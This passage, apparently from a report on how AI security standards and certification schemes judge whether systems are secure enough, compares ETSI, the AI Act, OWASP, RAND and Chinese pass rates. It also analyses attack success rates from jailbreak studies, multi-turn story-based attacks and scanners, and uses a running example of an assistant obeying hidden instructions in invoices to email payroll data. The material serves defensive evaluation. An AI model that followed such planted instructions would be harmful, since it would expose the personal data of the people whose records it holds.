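The method is harder to apply to attacks that aren't physical. In a biometric injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a deepfake video straight into the software. Under the 2025 FIDO Alliance requirements, the laboratory checks the vendor's description of its protections instead of attempting the attack. FIDO has since added requirements for detecting such attacks to one of its programmes, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium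 spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, but an ISO standard is probably almost two years from maturity.

Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes a clash between two approaches to testing in the work on that standard. Biometric testers ask how likely an attack is to succeed, while IT security testers ask "did I get in or not?" A criterion for AI needs to cover both how likely an attack is to succeed against an assistant that searches manuals and whether any attack succeeds against one that reads payroll data.

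### Lists of requirements

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. It sets requirements at four levels, and a laboratory checks each one. For example, a module must test an encryption algorithm before using it, and from the second level upwards, the casing of a hardware module must show if someone has tampered with it. Laboratories can apply these requirements consistently because each describes something they can inspect. But the requirements cover only the module. Even if the company encrypts its payroll database with a certified module, the assistant, which has permission to read the records, could still email them to a supplier.

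IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, bases its security levels (SLs) on the attacker instead. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* lists them. SL 1 covers accidental or casual violations. SL 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources and low motivation. SL 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and SL 4 assumes still more capable attackers. IEC explains that the owner groups equipment into zones and sets a target level for each according to its risk.

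The difference between the two standards is smaller in practice. The engineer Eugene Wypior writes in *IEC62443* that a control system reaches SL 3 by meeting 30 requirements on top of those for SL 2. The level is defined by the attacker a system should resist, but the system passes by meeting a checklist, so someone still has to show that the 30 features would stop that attacker. Motivation is also hard to measure. Common Criteria discusses it at length but gives it no points, partly because attackers' motivation rarely shows how likely they are to attack.

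### Criticisms of product certification

Critics usually complain that certification costs too much and takes too long. Methodically analyzing a complex product's whole design is slow, and the vendor may release a new version before the analysis ends. New attacks also appear during the evaluation. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security has evaluators repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final report. Supporters reply that vendors can reuse the results for components that already have certificates, and that evaluations can have fixed budgets. CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, estimates the work each task should take. This makes the cost predictable but limits how much effort the evaluator puts into finding vulnerabilities.

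Critics also object that a certificate covers a narrow configuration that customers may not use. *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, published by the laboratory iBeta, lists test letters by product and version. The Android version of a product called MyID, for example, has a letter from May 2026, and the iOS version has a separate one from July. Defenders can fairly answer that a precise scope makes the claim testable. Common Criteria also has rules for combining certified components. If the first evaluation assumed that an operating-system service was off and the combined product turns it on, the evaluator has to reconsider the weaknesses that the assumption had excluded. But nobody has to call an evaluator when a customer changes a setting, such as switching on the assistant's email tool.

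The most serious objection is that vendors usually choose and pay the laboratory, so a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. Some of the procedures also favour the vendor. Under the FIDO Alliance requirements, the vendor receives the recipes for the fakes well before the test and sees the report before FIDO does, and the laboratory is not allowed to show the report to anyone else. According to the Biometrics iTC, the technical group behind the Common Criteria scheme for biometrics, an evaluator who wants to fail a product that has completed all the set tests must justify why those tests were not enough.

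Defenders point out that the laboratories are supervised. Common Criteria expects each national scheme to check its evaluators' competence, for instance by having them present their findings or redoing their work. The FIDO Alliance accredits laboratories, approves the species they choose, and has them tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product. Fixed tests also protect vendors from arbitrary verdicts and make laboratories easier to compare. These measures should catch careless work, but they don't remove the laboratory's incentive to please its customer.

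### What carries over to AI

Attack-potential scoring would suit AI better if it scored the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. According to the FIDO Alliance requirements, an earlier biometric scheme called BEAT did this, but FIDO dropped the distinction for simplicity. An AI criterion should probably set its threshold on the effort needed to repeat an attack, and use the effort needed to find one to help estimate how soon somebody will find it. The scores would also need regular revision, as FIDO expects for its own attack levels when knowledge of an attack spreads.

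Android's practice of giving weaker sensors fewer privileges would also work well for AI systems. A payroll assistant that scored badly on tests with hidden instructions could lose its email tool, so the result would affect what the system may do as well as whether the company may install it.

The biometric percentages should not be applied to the AI assistant. Nothing normally limits a supplier to five invoices. If each invoice had an independent 7% chance of success, 100 invoices would give the supplier a 99.9% chance of at least one success. The supplier could also use the same text against every company with a similar assistant, without making a new fake for each victim.

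A limit for each type of attack is worth copying, but it requires a rule for what counts as a type. Under the FIDO Alliance requirements, a photograph from a different model of printer counts as a new species of attack, so a laboratory could in principle fill its Level A quota with photographs from six models of printer if FIDO approved the choice. The problem would be worse with prompts, because a test suite can generate thousands of rewordings in minutes. Without a rule for telling a new attack from a paraphrase, a laboratory that tested 14 versions of the same sentence could report that the assistant had passed 14 types of attack, just like a laboratory that tested 14 different methods.

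## What current AI security standards require

A standard can require a company to have a defence, to test its system, or to reach a certain result. The company assistant can meet a requirement to have an input filter even if the filter catches nothing, and a requirement to test even if 400 of the 500 attacks in a scan succeed. It can fail because of successful attacks only if the standard sets a threshold, such as the 7% limit that some biometric schemes place on successful fakes.

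Most AI security standards in force or in draft in October 2026 require defences and tests, and let the organisation that builds or runs the system set the threshold for passing. China's rules for generative AI contain numerical pass marks, but these mainly apply to tests of whether a model produces forbidden content.

### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

Europe's general standard for AI security began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document with 13 principles. When the government consulted on its plan in the summer of 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed it, and support for its individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures are weak evidence that the code would stop attacks, because principles that let each organisation decide how much security is enough are easy to support.

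The government always meant the code to become an international standard, and took it to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and began consulting national standards bodies in September. In December it adopted the code as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Companies can still choose whether to follow it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the AI life cycle.

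The 13 principles follow that life cycle. During design, an organisation trains its staff, designs the system to withstand attack, analyses threats and provides for human oversight. During development, it lists its assets, secures its infrastructure and suppliers, tests the system, and documents its data, models and prompts. At deployment, it tells users how the system handles their data and where it may fail. It then supplies updates and monitors the system's behaviour. At the end of the system's life, it disposes of data and models securely.

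ETSI assigns most of these duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who deploy and maintain it. The company with the assistant is probably both, since it wrote the system prompt and set the permissions. The outside firm that trained the model is a developer too.

Principle 9 is headed "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". It contains two requirements, marked by the word "shall". Developers must ensure that whatever they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". Operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", with the developers' support. Four recommendations, marked by "should", follow:

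- Both should use independent security testers with relevant skills.
- Developers should share their findings with operators.
- Developers should check that outputs do not let anyone reverse-engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data.
- Developers should check that outputs do not give operators or users unintended influence over the system.

The company can therefore test its own assistant and still comply. ETSI does not define "appropriate" or say how many attacks to try, and no result counts as a failure. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software, but no provision mentions it.

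Principle 2 requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but it puts no limit on the attacker's skill, time or access. An assessor could use it to fail a badly vulnerable assistant. However, a strict reading would exclude every current language model, and a lenient assessor could accept almost anything with a filter. Principle 3 allows operators to weigh the cost of a control against their "corporate risk tolerance", so in practice the company decides whether its system is secure enough.

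Other provisions are more useful to a tester. Operators must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the company can't rely on its supplier's benchmark scores alone. The organisation must also revisit its threat model whenever someone adds or changes a setting, such as switching on the email tool. By contrast, a product can keep its Common Criteria certificate after a customer changes a setting. ETSI recommends, but does not require, treating a major update as a new model and testing it again. When a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell the users. This rule is sensible for prompt injection, which may never have a complete remedy.

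In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post from the UK department that developed the code, Hall describes the standard as turning secure-by-design principles into "clear, testable requirements". Some of the requirements are clear and testable. For example, anyone can check whether an organisation has published a vulnerability disclosure policy, or whether a developer has released cryptographic hashes (short codes that let a customer verify that a file is authentic). It is much harder to check whether protections for model weights are "proportionate" or a pre-project assessment was "thorough", because competent assessors could easily disagree.

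ETSI TS 104 216 might settle such disagreements. It is a specification for conformity assessment, a formal check that a product or organisation meets a standard's requirements, and EN 304 223 refers to it as guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a January 2026 note from the British technology trade association techUK, described the specification as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Even after publication it may not be binding, because EN 304 223 lists it among references that are "not required for conformance". For now, an organisation that claims to meet EN 304 223 has to work out for itself how to prove it.

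Other ETSI documents could fill some of the gaps. The technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (ETSI, 2024) discusses criteria for judging whether a set of tests is adequate. One is neuron coverage, which measures how much of a neural network the test inputs activate. It could reveal that a test suite was too narrow, but it doesn't set a limit on how many attacks may succeed. TS 104 008 sets out a method for assessing an AI system continuously, because ETSI (2026) considers a one-off audit insufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. The method covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security. It addresses how long a verdict should last, but a company still needs criteria to check the system against. A planned report, TR 104 159, will apply the principles to generative AI, with what ETSI calls "more prescriptive specifications"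 where necessary. Its announced subjects include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so much of it will probably concern how people use AI systems rather than how they attack them.

### "Appropriate" cybersecurity under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, legally requires high-risk AI systems to be secure. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. An assistant that answers employees' questions would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would.

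Article 15 gives no figure for the appropriate level. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers (the organisations that develop a system or put their name to it) to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Providers set these metrics and thresholds themselves, but must do so before testing. For most of the listed purposes, they also check their own conformity without an outside assessor.

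These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the listed purposes and in August 2027 to regulated products. An EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The EU relies on technical standards to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria engineers can apply. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standard for Article 15 is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have published in draft. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to conformity assessment, which it expects to revise as the standards and the law develop.

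The draft reached public enquiry in May 2026, about eight months after its target date. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German listing of the draft, gave 15 July as the deadline for comments. A formal vote follows the enquiry, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page for the draft. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the final standard on 12 January 2027. If they meet that date, providers will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before the first deadline.

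According to its scope, prEN 18282 will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Such criteria are more limited than a rule for when a system is secure enough. One might show that a scanner finds enough of the hidden instructions in incoming documents, but an AI assistant using that scanner could still be insecure because it has too many permissions or several adequate defences fail together.

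The draft has a short clause headed "Acceptance criteria". The clauses on exploitation testing and red-team testing and the chapter on documentation all start on the same page (page 39), so the clause can hardly include a numerical limit for each type of attack. It probably has providers set and justify their own limits, which would fit Article 9. But criteria may also appear among the measures in other chapters, and the draft may change before the vote.

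The draft's table of contents covers most of what a criterion must specify, with headings for the system's scope, the threats, the attacker's knowledge, the design of tests, the events that trigger new tests, and the acceptance of risk. It has no heading for how much time or money the attacker can spend. The chapter on measures has about two pages on data poisoning and about one on threats specific to generative AI, the category that includes the company assistant, though the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection.

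The introduction allows a provider to replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable because defences for AI are immature, and a fixed list could force providers to install something useless. But it also lets a provider argue against an expensive measure it dislikes, and when the provider assesses itself, nobody outside has to accept the argument before the product goes on sale.

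Conventional cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope. If an applicant-ranking system leaked CVs because of a misconfigured database, other standards would cover that fault. CEN-CENELEC intend people to use the standards together, but an attacker needs only one weak point, so someone has to check for gaps between them.

### OWASP's checklist

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, which reached version 1.0 in 2026, is much more specific. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on topics from training data to agents and monitoring. OWASP modelled it on its older standard for web applications and wants a person to be able to verify every requirement.

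Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends it as the minimum for most production systems. Level 3 adds defences against sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. The payroll assistant would belong at Level 2 or above because it processes personal data. But the organisation chooses its own level, and OWASP leaves the method of risk assessment to other frameworks.

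A machine can check some of the requirements. C9.4.3, for instance, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A script could compare the dates on the assistant's access keys with the company's written schedule. As worded, the requirement sets no limit on how long a key can stay in use, so a company that replaced its keys every ten years, on schedule, would comply.

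Other requirements need judgement to assess. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a partial Japanese translation of one chapter, includes the English text of a requirement to verify that "refusal and safe-completion guardrails are enforced" against disallowed types of content. The text seems to come from a draft, so version 1.0 may word it differently. An assessor can see whether a guardrail exists, but has to decide which content it should block and how many failures are acceptable before it no longer counts as "enforced". If the model refuses 98 harmful requests out of 100, one assessor could pass it and another could fail it. The next requirement in the translation concerns a suite of tests that includes jailbreak attempts. These tests would produce a number, though assessors could still disagree about whether it was good enough.

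With a checklist, as with IEC 62443 for industrial plants, someone still has to show that the listed features would stop the intended attacker. OWASP's levels do not set a maximum attack success rate. But the list is useful for purchasing, because a buyer can put a numbered requirement in a contract, and OWASP freezes each released version, so the requirement will not change during the contract. It is also useful for audits, because a companion wiki gives audit steps for each requirement and notes where tools are immature or research questions remain open.

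### RAND, NIST and ISO

Unlike the standards above, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, specifies how much effort by an attacker a system should withstand. It covers one type of attack, the theft of a model's weights, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs with several days and up to about $1,000. Level 3 should stop around ten experienced professionals, such as a criminal syndicate, with several months and $1 million. Level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with roughly 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

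RAND's levels describe attackers much better than words like "sophisticated" or "realistic" do, because a developer and a critic can at least agree on what a claim to Level 3 means. Testing the claim is harder. A red team could imitate the Level 1 attacker in a week, but testing Level 5 would require a $1 billion trial break-in, which nobody is going to fund. RAND recommends defences for each level, so a developer that claims a high level mostly has to argue from the defences it has installed. The levels also don't help the company with the assistant much, because its supplier holds the weights.

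One of NIST's two relevant projects is a set of control overlays for AI, proposed in an August 2025 concept paper. The overlays adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to uses such as generative AI assistants and agents, specifying which controls an organisation should apply and how. The catalogue includes penetration testing, so an overlay can require a test as well as a defence, but it does not set a maximum attack success rate.

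The second project, a 2026 draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), gives voluntary guidance on planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. It does not set a common threshold, but it could make different laboratories' results easier to compare, and any common threshold would depend on such comparisons.

ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on security threats to AI systems, is also guidance. The European draft takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, which it still cited as a draft in May 2026. Shared definitions matter because laboratories could not apply a limit on prompt injections consistently if they disagreed on what counts as one.

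### China's pass rates

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003) in February 2024. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in both titles, means both safety and security, and most of the testing in TC260-003 concerns what English-speaking specialists would call safety or content control.

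Under TC260-003, a provider must compile a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must then test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. The provider has to check the answers using people, keywords and a classification model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable under each method.

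Two smaller question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other at least 500 that it should answer. The provider samples at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. With samples of exactly 300, it may answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and refuse up to 15 it should answer. Like the FIDO Alliance's limit on rejecting rightful users, the second limit stops a provider from passing with a system that refuses everything.

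These figures are from the 2024 document, and the national standard may differ in detail. They show that a standards body can set a numerical pass mark for a language model, with a sample size and a method for judging answers. Providers can run the tests themselves or hire someone else to, and they submit the assessment to the authorities when they register a service. Officials can therefore ask for the numerical results as well as proof that testing took place.

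The test is a limited measure of security, though. Someone who wants a forbidden answer will try a jailbreak, and a 95% refusal rate on direct questions does not show how the model would respond to one. The provider also compiles its own question bank, so it can train the model on similar questions. And because the test consists of questions put to the model, it does not check whether instructions in a supplier's PDF can make an agent send an email.

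### The documents compared

The last column of the table refers to the eight elements of a sufficiency criterion: system boundary, threat model, attacker effort, test procedure, rule for counting successes, threshold, period of validity, and who decides. "Partly" means that the document addresses an element but leaves important choices to the organisation.

| Document | Requires defences | Requires tests | Threshold for results | How conformity is checked | Elements it fixes |
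|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes, before release and deployment | None | Assessment specification TS 104 216 in development | Partly: period of validity, who decides |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | Yes, before sale or use | Provider sets its own in advance | Mostly by the provider for listed purposes | Partly: threat model, threshold |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Yes | Yes | Has acceptance criteria, probably without numbers | Route to presumed conformity with the AI Act, once the EU cites it | Partly: most elements, but no heading for attacker effort |
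| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Yes, at three levels | Yes | No attack success rate attached to the levels | By developers, auditors or buyers | Partly: test procedure |
| NIST control overlays (in development) | Yes, for organisations that adopt them | Some, such as penetration tests | None | Under existing procedures for NIST's controls | Partly: system boundary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | No, advises on method | None | No check | Partly: test procedure |
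| ISO/IEC 27090 | No, offers guidance | No | None | No check | Partly: threat model |
| RAND security levels | Recommends them | Recommends them | None | No formal check | Threat model and attacker effort, for weight theft |
| TC260-003, basis of GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes | Yes | 90% acceptable answers; at least 95% and at most 5% refusals | By the provider or a hired assessor, with a report to the authorities | Test procedure and threshold; partly counting |

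A company can't combine the best entry from each row. RAND's attacker budgets apply to attackers trying to steal model weights, while an outsider using prompt injection may need only a few hours and no money. The Chinese percentages apply to test questions, and nobody has shown that 90% is a sensible threshold for anything else.

The payroll assistant's model obeyed hidden instructions in 5 of 500 test documents. By running that test, the company met its duty under EN 304 223 to test before deployment, regardless of the result. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not apply. The assistant could rotate its credentials on schedule, as OWASP asks, and still email payroll records to a supplier. It could also answer all the Chinese test questions acceptably, because those questions would not be placed inside documents such as invoices.

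The most useful rule here may be the EN 304 223 requirement that developers and operators grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions. If the assistant doesn't need to send email while it reads a supplier's document, the rule leads to withdrawing the email tool at that point, as David C also advises. When nobody knows how to remove a weakness from the model, requiring a control like this can protect people better than setting a threshold for the model's behaviour.

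But some employees will need the assistant to read an invoice and email the supplier about it. The assistant then needs permission to send email, and the company has to decide what rate of successful attacks to accept. Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to write that rate down before testing. This assistant is not high-risk, so the company may choose the rate after testing or never choose one.

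## What an attack success rate measures

A company that limits how many attacks may succeed usually compares that limit with the attack success rate. When an automated suite planted 500 documents in the payroll assistant, the model followed the instructions in five, a rate of 1%. That rate depends on the test as well as the assistant, and it would be different with other documents, another judge or another way of counting repeated attempts.

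Suppose the suite had loaded each document 50 times and counted it as a success if the model obeyed it at least once. If each load had an independent 1% chance of working, the rate would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or almost 40%, for the same assistant. A rate therefore describes a combination of the model or system, the attack method, the judge and the sampling plan. The sampling plan sets which goals the attacker pursues, how many attempts each goal gets, and how the results of those attempts combine into one verdict.

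### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds across a whole population of attacks. To define that population, testers have to state attackers' goals and how common each goal is, attackers' access and resources, and what counts as a real success. The test prompts are a sample of the goals, and the judge only approximates the definition of success.

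Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a good estimate of its own probability (measurement validity). In medicine, for example, comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would violate conceptual coherence, however many patients took part.

Chouldechova and colleagues find the same mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreaks against the model Llama 2 13B. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and scored 31%. The other varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and scored 89%. But GCG got one response per request, while the other method got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings) and needed only one to work. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in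 392 tries about 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't establish which method is better.

They then reran part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. More randomness mainly raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which greatly raises the chance of at least one success in 49 tries. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83% worked at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries per request, while the plain requests scored 31% with one try each. The judges differed slightly, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

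The test prompts can also make an attack success rate invalid, because a model that answers harmless questions gets a high rate without being insecure. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

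Comparing two systems' attack success rates can still mislead even when the same judge scores both. Suppose testers send 100 attacks to each system, and 50 succeed against each. On the first system, the judge catches 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 failures, so it reports 46%. On the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so it reports 60%. The second system looks much less secure, although the judge is right 80 times out of 100 on both.

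These conditions apply to comparisons, but a single real success proves that a weakness exists, no matter how the testers counted it. The payroll assistant must allow no success within the stated effort, so whether the five successes were real matters more than whether the rate was 1% or 2%. For the manuals assistant, a limit of 2 successes per 100 attempts means little until the criterion also specifies the attacks and the judge.

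### Nine models and 25 attacks

The AVISE experiment by Lempinen and colleagues is published in enough detail to separate these influences. They took 25 of the 560 attacks in an earlier study, choosing requests that would be harmful whatever the model's purpose. Each attack hides a forbidden request in a story told over several turns. They ran all 25 against nine open models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, once with fixed prompts and once with a small model rewriting the prompts. A judge built on the same small model checked whether the final answer contained harmful instructions. Lempinen and colleagues then read all 450 conversations and decided whether the answer could realistically help someone commit a crime.

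The table gives the number of successes out of 25. The hand-checked figures come from adding up the published verdicts on individual cases.

| Target model | With helper: judge | With helper: hand check | Without helper: judge | Without helper: hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21 | 21 | 9 | 7 |
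| Mistral 3.2 24B | 10 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 17 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 10 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Total of 225 | 113 | 108 | 60 | 19 |

The success rate depended heavily on the attack method. On the same forbidden topics, none of the attacks on the three Llama models worked without the helper, but about two-thirds worked with it. A company that tested only with fixed prompts could have chosen a Llama model for its apparent resistance. A more determined attacker might well succeed even more often.

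A test of 25 cases also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Lempinen and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method. If a share p of n attacks succeeds, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. For the judge's count of 2 successes in 25 against Qwen 3.5, the interval is 2% to 25%. For 3 successes against Nemotron Super, it is 4% to 30%. Nobody could tell from this test which of the two resists the attack better, and the hand check in fact puts them in the opposite order. The test can separate both from Ministral 3, whose interval is 65% to 94%. With 8 successes in 100 attacks, the interval would narrow to between 4% and 15%, which is still too wide to check a limit such as 7%.

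Wilson's formula also treats the 25 cases as independent draws from all the attacks that matter. Lempinen and colleagues picked the cases by hand, and 24 of them repeat five topics under different cover stories. With the helper, attacks on one of those topics worked in 7 of 45 runs across the nine models, compared with 101 of 180 runs for all other attacks. A suite with more cases on that topic would have produced a lower rate for the same models, and the interval does not account for this.

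The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. For Nemotron Nano without the helper, the judge counted 13 successes, with an interval of 33% to 70%, but a hand check found only 2, or 8%. The judge's count made it the most vulnerable of the nine models without the helper, though Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 were much more vulnerable by the hand check.

### How the judge's errors change the rate

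Adding up the nine models gives the following comparison between the judge and the hand check.

| | With helper | Without helper |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 101 | 16 |
| False alarms | 12 | 44 |
| Missed successes | 7 | 3 |
| Correct passes | 105 | 162 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 50.2% | 26.7% |
| Success rate according to the hand check | 48.0% | 8.4% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were true) | 0.89 | 0.27 |

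In their text, Lempinen and colleagues give the true success rates as 47% and 7%, slightly below what these counts imply. Leaving out the three successes that the judge missed gives the 7%.

With the helper, the judge's overall success rate was close to the true rate because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. Without the helper, the judge's rate was more than three times the true rate. The judge's results therefore understated the helper's effect: adding the helper less than doubled the success rate measured by the judge, but multiplied the hand-checked rate by almost six.

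Precision fell for two reasons. First, the judge wrongly flagged 21% of failed attacks as successes without the helper, compared with 10% with it. Lempinen and colleagues had written its instructions for conversations that stayed on course, and many drifted without the helper. Second, fewer attacks succeeded without the helper, which left more failures to misread and would have lowered precision even if the judge had worked equally well in both settings. With 19 real successes and the error rates it had with the helper, the judge would have raised about 18 true alarms and 21 false ones, a precision of about 0.46. A well-defended system will therefore tend to produce a higher share of false alarms than a badly defended one, even with the same judge.

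Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the judge works. The judge agreed with the hand check in 92% of cases with the helper, the figure in Lempinen and colleagues' abstract, and in 79% without it. But where the helper was not used, a program that declared every attack a failure would also have been right 92% of the time. Lempinen and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which does not reward that strategy. It was 0.83 with the helper and 0.40 without it.

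The hand check is also limited, because Lempinen and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, find some answers hard to classify. These answers explained how to detect a crime but included details a criminal could use.

### Why a correction does not transfer

If testers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can try to correct its rate. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the share of real successes that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of failures that it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the judge will then report a rate of

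p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term is true alarms and the second is false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with q₁ and q₀ estimated from a sample of human-labelled answers.

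A tester with a limited budget might label one sample and use the same correction everywhere. The AVISE counts show what can go wrong. With the helper, q₁ was 101/108, or 0.935, and q₀ was 105/117, or 0.897. Suppose a tester applies these values to the runs without the helper, where the judge raised 60 alarms in 225 cases, a rate of 0.267. The corrected rate is

(0.267 + 0.897 − 1) / (0.935 + 0.897 − 1) = 0.197,

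or about 20%. This is better than the judge's own 27%, but it is still more than twice the true 8.4%. The models, the judge and the topics were all the same in both settings. Only the way of writing the prompts had changed, and that was enough to double the false alarm rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same problem when testers share a correction between two models. The formula's denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is Youden's J, a measure of judge quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by J, a poor judge magnifies any error in the correction.

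Fiedler's data come from exam questions rather than attacks, but they show how much less reliable a judge can be on one model's answers than on another's. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the more accurate one appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In his simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave worse results than no correction.

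He advises labelling a separate sample for each model, and reporting J and the difference in J before relying on a corrected comparison. He doesn't think that a difference that could be zero is enough to justify sharing a correction between models. For attack tests, the AVISE results suggest labelling a separate sample for each attack method too. The extra labelling is expensive and reduces the savings that made an automated judge attractive.

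The company can avoid much of the expense when a successful attack leaves a trace. For instance, it can plant fake payroll records and check whether any appear in outgoing email.

### Four scanners, four models

Commercial buyers are more likely to see a scanner's output than a research paper's confusion matrix. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 prompts. The table gives the jailbreak success rates that the scanners themselves reported.

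| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

Command R is the most vulnerable of the four models in garak's tests and the second least vulnerable in PyRIT's. GPT-4o would meet a 20% limit with PyRIT or Giskard and exceed it with garak or CyberSecEval. The scanners use different attacks, and "jailbreak" is a broad category, so the disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is broken. But a standard that set a maximum jailbreak rate without naming the test would let a vendor choose the scanner that gave the lowest figure.

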